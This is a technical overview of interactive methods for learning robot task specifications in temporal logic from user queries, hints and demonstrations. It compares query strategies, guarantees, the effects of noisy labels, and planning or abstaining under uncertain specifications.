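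*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* used simulations to compare learning from demonstrations with learning from questions. Each learner started with two demonstrations of a waypoint task. One then received up to six more demonstrations, while the other performed up to six trial runs and asked whether each was acceptable. Both became about equally certain, but the learner that asked questions came closer to the true formula, and its lead grew with the number of runs. The paper suggests that repeated demonstrations may have made the other learner confident in a formula that was too restrictive.

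The questioning learner chose the runs whose verdicts were most uncertain. Suppose it assigns 70% probability to the rule "place the bowl" and 30% to "place the plate, then the bowl". Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both rules, so a verdict on that run doesn't distinguish them. Placing only the bowl satisfies the first rule but violates the second, so a verdict on that run eliminates one of them.

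### Two kinds of question

A membership query asks whether a particular trace is acceptable. An equivalence query asks whether a whole formula or automaton is correct and, if not, requests a counterexample, a trace that it misclassifies. Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) uses both to find the smallest DFA that accepts exactly the intended traces.

Equivalence queries are too hard for most users, since even experienced reviewers often approve a wrong formula. Anyone who could answer them reliably could probably have written the formula.

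A learner can approximate an equivalence query by asking for verdicts on many random traces. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the number needed after r rounds of corrections as (ln(1/δ) + (r + 1) ln 2)/ε, where ε is the tolerated error rate and δ is the tolerated chance of failing to detect a higher one. With both at 5%, the learner needs 74 traces to test its first guess and 213 after ten rounds of corrections. A person would take much longer than a program to label that many traces.

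*Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries* (2022) points out that membership queries alone can identify a target only if some finite set of examples distinguishes it from every other candidate. Ten Cate and colleagues showed that no finite set does this in full LTLf, so a learner that relies only on membership queries has to restrict the formulas it considers, for instance by size.

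### Comparing a hypothesis with its rivals

The method of Roy and Huang needs only verdicts on traces, plus optional answers in English. It works as follows:

1. The user labels a few starting traces.
2. The learner lists every formula within a size limit that agrees with the labels, and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis.
3. It picks another formula from the list, called a rival.
4. It looks for a trace on which the hypothesis and the rival disagree. If there is none, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner discards the rival without asking anything.
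5. If there is one, the user labels it. The label contradicts either the hypothesis or the rival. If it contradicts the hypothesis, the rival takes its place. The learner also deletes every other formula that the label contradicts.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until no formula on the list differs from the hypothesis.

For step 4, the learner goes through possible traces one step at a time and rewrites each formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. For example, if the candidates are ¬recharge U drying and F drying, a first step on a recharge tile turns the first formula into "false" and leaves the second unchanged. A second step on a drying tile then satisfies the second formula, so the trace *recharge, drying* separates the two. The search tries short traces first, which keeps the questions short.

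In the delivery-robot example, the user wants every pickup to lead to a later delivery, with no other pickup in between. The user starts with two labeled examples, an accepted one where a delivery follows a pickup and a rejected one where both happen at the same step. Many formulas fit these labels, including the four below.

| Formula | *pickup* | *pickup, nothing, deliver* | *pickup, pickup, deliver* |
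| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G(pickup → ¬deliver) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| G(pickup → X deliver) | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| G(pickup → F X deliver) | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), the target | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| The user | rejects | accepts | rejects |

Three answers are enough to eliminate the three wrong formulas. The last question comes from the actual run, which had many more formulas to eliminate. In that run, the answer refuted the third formula, and the learner replaced it with the target. The learner also asked whether anything required was missing, and the user replied that the object should be delivered after a pickup. The learner needed 16 labels with this hint, counting the first two, and 20 without it.

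The last question also makes the user decide whether the robot may collect two objects before delivering. Some users won't have thought about this and won't mind either way. The method doesn't let them answer "don't care", so their guess becomes part of the specification.

### Results on 36 targets

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 20 formulas over free traces, in which any sequence of events can occur, and on 16 formulas in simulated environments: an office, a taxi service and two layouts with a locked door. Each run began with ten labelled traces. When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, it identified the target in all 180 runs. It needed an average of 6.2 further labels for free traces and 2.5 in the simulated environments.

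These small numbers are plausible even for lists that came from up to 5.1 million generated formulas. If every answer halved the list, 23 answers would reduce 5.1 million formulas to one, and many of the formulas are equivalent anyway. The largest targets took 20.9 labels on average, including the first ten.

Comparing only three rivals per round saved at most 3.8 questions on average, which did not justify the loss in accuracy. The learner identified the target in only 64 to 100 of the 100 free runs, depending on the order of the rivals, and in 40 to 64 of the 80 environment runs. On free traces, the worst order put the rivals most similar to the hypothesis first. Those rivals are often the hypothesis written differently, so the learner had no question to ask and stopped.

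### Right and wrong hints

The learner can ask the user for hints at two levels. At the first level, the user picks a type of problem, such as a missing event or a wrong order. At the second, the user names the events involved, and the answer becomes a formula that every acceptable trace should satisfy. The learner can use a hint to decide which candidate specifications to compare first, or to narrow the list. The table shows first-level hints, with all candidates compared.

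| Hint | Free runs that identified the target | Average labels | Environment runs that identified the target | Average labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 of 100 | 16.2 | 80 of 80 | 12.5 |
| Right, narrows the list | 100 of 100 | 14.6 | 80 of 80 | 10.5 |
| Wrong, changes only the order | 100 of 100 | 15.7 | 80 of 80 | 12.6 |
| Wrong, narrows the list | 74 of 100 | 13.7 | 43 of 80 | 8.8 |

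Correct second-level hints also saved about two labels. Wrong ones were worse than wrong first-level hints: with them, only 58 of 100 free runs identified the target.

The coloured grid shows how a wrong hint can go uncorrected. Suppose the user says that the robot must dry off before it recharges, forgetting that a robot that is already dry can recharge right away. The learner translates this as ¬recharge U drying and keeps only formulas that reject every short trace the hint rejects. All of them reject *plain, recharge*, in which a dry robot recharges, so the learner never asks about that trace. The mistake remains unless one of the starting traces shows a dry robot recharging.

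Narrowing the list saves about two labels when the hint is right but can remove the target when it's wrong. Unless the user's hints are very reliable, it seems better to use them only for the order.

### The two guarantees

Roy and Huang prove that the learner ends with a formula equivalent to the target if four conditions hold:

- The target is among the formulas searched.
- Every label is correct.
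- The learner finds a distinguishing trace whenever one exists.
- It compares all rivals and doesn't use hints to narrow the list.

The proof is that each answer eliminates either the hypothesis or the rival, along with every formula equivalent to it, and a correct answer never eliminates the target. So if the class contains N formulas that differ in meaning, the learner asks at most N − 1 questions after the starting traces. This bound can be in the thousands or millions, so the theorem doesn't explain the small averages above, which are experimental.

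The second guarantee is probabilistic and holds even if the target isn't in the class. The learner fixes its final formula and asks the user to label P new traces drawn at random from a stated distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, either some label contradicts the formula or the formula's error rate on that distribution is at most ln(1/δ)/P. For δ = 0.05, the bound is 5% after 60 agreeing labels and 0.1% after about 3,000.

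The usefulness of these tests depends on where the traces come from. The wrong formulas tested came from the runs that compared only three rivals. On free traces, 60 random tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In environments, 60 tests exposed three of 135, and 300 tests exposed 21. The undetected formulas misjudged at most 0.2% of random runs, and a formula with that error rate passes 300 tests more than half the time. A controller that optimises against such a formula may still steer towards the few traces that the formula misjudges.

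### When an answer is wrong

In the main experiments, a program evaluated the true formula on each trace, so every label was correct. People can mislabel traces, and a single wrong label permanently removes the true formula from the list of candidates. If a user mislabels each trace with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance of 16 correct labels is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. Having three such users label each trace and taking the majority raises the chance to about 89%, but requires 48 labels instead of 16.

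The learner also cannot detect the error from its list. The hypothesis and the rival disagree about every queried trace, so one of them survives whatever the user answers. The list therefore never becomes empty, and the learner finishes normally with a wrong formula.

L*-style learners can recover from some wrong answers because they ask far more questions. Ye and colleagues tested one on several hundred random automata. The learned automaton was usually closer to the original than the noisy answers were when errors were random, but the learner reproduced errors that followed a pattern. Human mistakes probably often follow a pattern, since a person who misunderstands when the robot counts as wet will misjudge every trace that involves this condition in the same way, and three people who read the same instructions may all make the same mistake.

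The same worry applies when a language model answers the questions instead of a person. In *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues use a language model to answer the membership queries from a description of the task. This saves the user a lot of labelling, but if the model misreads one phrase of the description, it may give consistently wrong answers.

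Simulated users are common in this research. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents a tool that translates English statements about Java methods into assertions. Among the assertions the code passes, the tool keeps the one that looks most faithful to the English, and it does the same among those the code fails. It then asks the user about a case that separates the two, such as inserting `null` into a list. This sensibly avoids assuming that the code is correct. In the experiments, however, a program with access to the correct assertion answered the questions in place of users.

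In the table-setting study in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, each of the 27 participants gave two demonstrations and judged three trial runs. The robot then set the table correctly in all three tests for every participant. However, the most probable formula was the true one for only 16 participants, so passing three tests didn't mean that the robot had the right formula. The tasks involved just five objects, and the method treated every judgement as correct.

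### When the target isn't on the list

If the intended formula exceeds the size limit, or needs a proposition that the designer left out, the learner can still finish with a formula that fits every answer. Roy and Huang set the limit to one more than each target's size, which a user wouldn't know, and they leave removing this assumption to future work.

Raising the limit sharply increases the number of formulas the learner generates. With three propositions, it generated about 536,000 formulas at a limit of 7, 3.9 million at 8, and 31.4 million at 9, where a run took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The three grid rules together would need a limit of 15, which at that rate of growth would mean trillions of formulas.

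Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, show that a low limit on formula size can exclude the target. Their tool, LtlTalk, starts from an English command and one demonstration, generates five candidate formulas, and asks questions until one is left. With a limit of 4, it found the target in 38 of 50 runs after an average of 2.4 questions per run. It never found the target for two of the ten tasks, which needed formulas of size 5.

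The questions identified the target in all 38 runs where it was among the five candidates. Before any questions, it was the top-ranked candidate in only 15 runs. When the researchers raised the limit to 5, the tool still got one task wrong. The task was to fetch one item from each of two places, but the tool inferred that the robot must visit them in a fixed order. All five candidates fitted the demonstration but were wrong, so choosing between them couldn't help.

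LtlTalk also creates labels that nobody has checked. It assumes that a demonstrator stops as soon as the task is done, so it labels every shorter version of the demonstration unacceptable. Without this assumption, the number of successful runs fell from 38 to 16. But if an operator drives the robot to the charger and then parks it to one side, the tool will label stopping at the charger unacceptable, even if reaching the charger was the whole task.

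### Questions about other environments

Restricting questions to feasible traces spares the user from judging impossible events, but it leaves some rules indistinguishable. In the taxi environment, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" accept the same feasible traces, because a taxi can't deliver someone it hasn't picked up. The identification theorem for environments guarantees only a formula that agrees with the target on the environment's feasible traces.

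On a grid without lava, "recharge" and "recharge and never touch lava" allow the same paths, so the learner discards one of them without asking. Since it starts from the smallest formula, it would normally keep "recharge". In Roy and Huang's experiments, the learner discarded about 300 rivals per run this way in environments, compared with 12 to 20 on free traces. Many were probably the same formula written differently, but others could be rules that differ in other environments. The learner asks few questions in environments partly because it never asks about these rivals.

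With free traces, the learner could ask about *lava, recharge*, which the user would reject. It might also ask about a robot that is on lava and on a charger at the same moment. The user could only guess at the answer to that second question, and the learner would treat the guess as a fact about the task.

Gavran and colleagues improve on this by generating a new world along with the trace. In their example, a user asks for one red item from a certain tile and demonstrates by taking a red item. The tool then shows a world where that tile holds only a green triangle, and the robot takes it. The user rejects this, which eliminates "take any item". Next, the tool shows a world where the tile holds two red items, and the robot takes one of them by a route that avoids water. The user accepts, which eliminates both "take every red item" and a formula that required crossing water first. The tool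 searches for simple worlds and short traces so that the user can judge them quickly.

A tool like this could add a lava tile to a map that has none and ask the user whether the robot may cross it. It would do this only if its vocabulary included lava and one candidate specification allowed crossing lava while another forbade it.

### Planning with several formulas

A robot may have to act before anyone has answered enough questions to single out one formula. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* describes four ways to plan with a probability distribution over formulas. The robot can try to satisfy the most probable formula, as many formulas as possible, the most probable formulas up to a chosen total probability, or whichever achievable set of formulas has the highest total probability.

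Under the last option, a run's score is the total probability of the formulas it satisfies minus the total probability of those it violates. In the earlier example, placing only the bowl scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while placing the plate and then the bowl scores 1. So the robot places the plate first, even though it assigns only a 30% probability to this being required.

When no run satisfies every formula, different ways of choosing among them can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose two formulas with probabilities of 5% and 15% forbid a waypoint, and a third with 80% requires it. A robot that satisfies as many formulas as possible avoids the waypoint, while one that weights the formulas by probability visits it.

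The researchers tested three of the options on the dinner table with eight pieces, using the distribution learned from 30 demonstrations. That distribution contained 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most probable.

| What the robot tried to satisfy | Formulas used | Different placement orders in 20,000 simulated runs | Runs that broke a true rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The most probable formula | 1 | 10,215, including invalid ones | 10,080 |
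| The most probable formulas, up to 70% | 3 | 4,882 | 13 |
| The most probable formulas, up to 90% | 4 | 4,253 | 5 |
| As much probability as possible | 25 | 1,962 | 3 |

Relying on the single best-guess formula was clearly a mistake here, since about half the runs broke a rule that it lacked. Adding two more formulas almost eliminated the violations. Neither was the true formula, which ranked fourth, but the three together evidently contained the rules that mattered. Going from three formulas to 25 prevented only ten more violations in 20,000 runs and reduced the number of different orders by 60%.

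A robot choosing at random among the 6,720 orders the true rules allow would use about 6,400 of them in 20,000 runs, more than three times as many as the most cautious robot used.

Losing those orders does no harm while all the pieces are within reach. But if one candidate requires placing the fork before the spoon and the fork is missing, a robot that must satisfy every candidate can't place the spoon either, even if nobody cares about the order.

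### Stopping or asking for help

A system can refuse to act when candidate specifications disagree, instead of obeying all of them. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses conformal prediction to do this when translating English into temporal logic. The method uses tasks with known answers to decide how many candidates to keep, so that the right one is among them with a chosen probability. It asks the user for help when it can't narrow the candidates down. For target success rates of 95%, 97% and 99%, it translated 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2% of the tasks correctly, and asked for help in 0%, 2.5% and 4% of them. It rarely needed help, but the test tasks resembled the ones used for calibration.

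*SCP-NL2TL* (2026), whose system either returns one formula or abstains, points out that keeping the right formula in a candidate set doesn't limit how often an accepted formula is wrong. Suppose a system handles 100 tasks and its set contains the right formula in 95 of them. In 90 tasks the set contains several formulas, so the system abstains. In the other ten it contains only one, which the system executes. If the five sets that lack the right formula are all among those ten, half of the executed formulas are wrong.

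A system can make few mistakes by abstaining often, so its error rate means little without the share of tasks it completes. Bayat and Jungers's system, for example, always abstains at their strictest risk target.

Abstaining also depends on the candidate specifications differing in the right ways. If none of them has a rule about lava, a short route through lava will satisfy them all, and the robot will have no reason to stop or ask a question.
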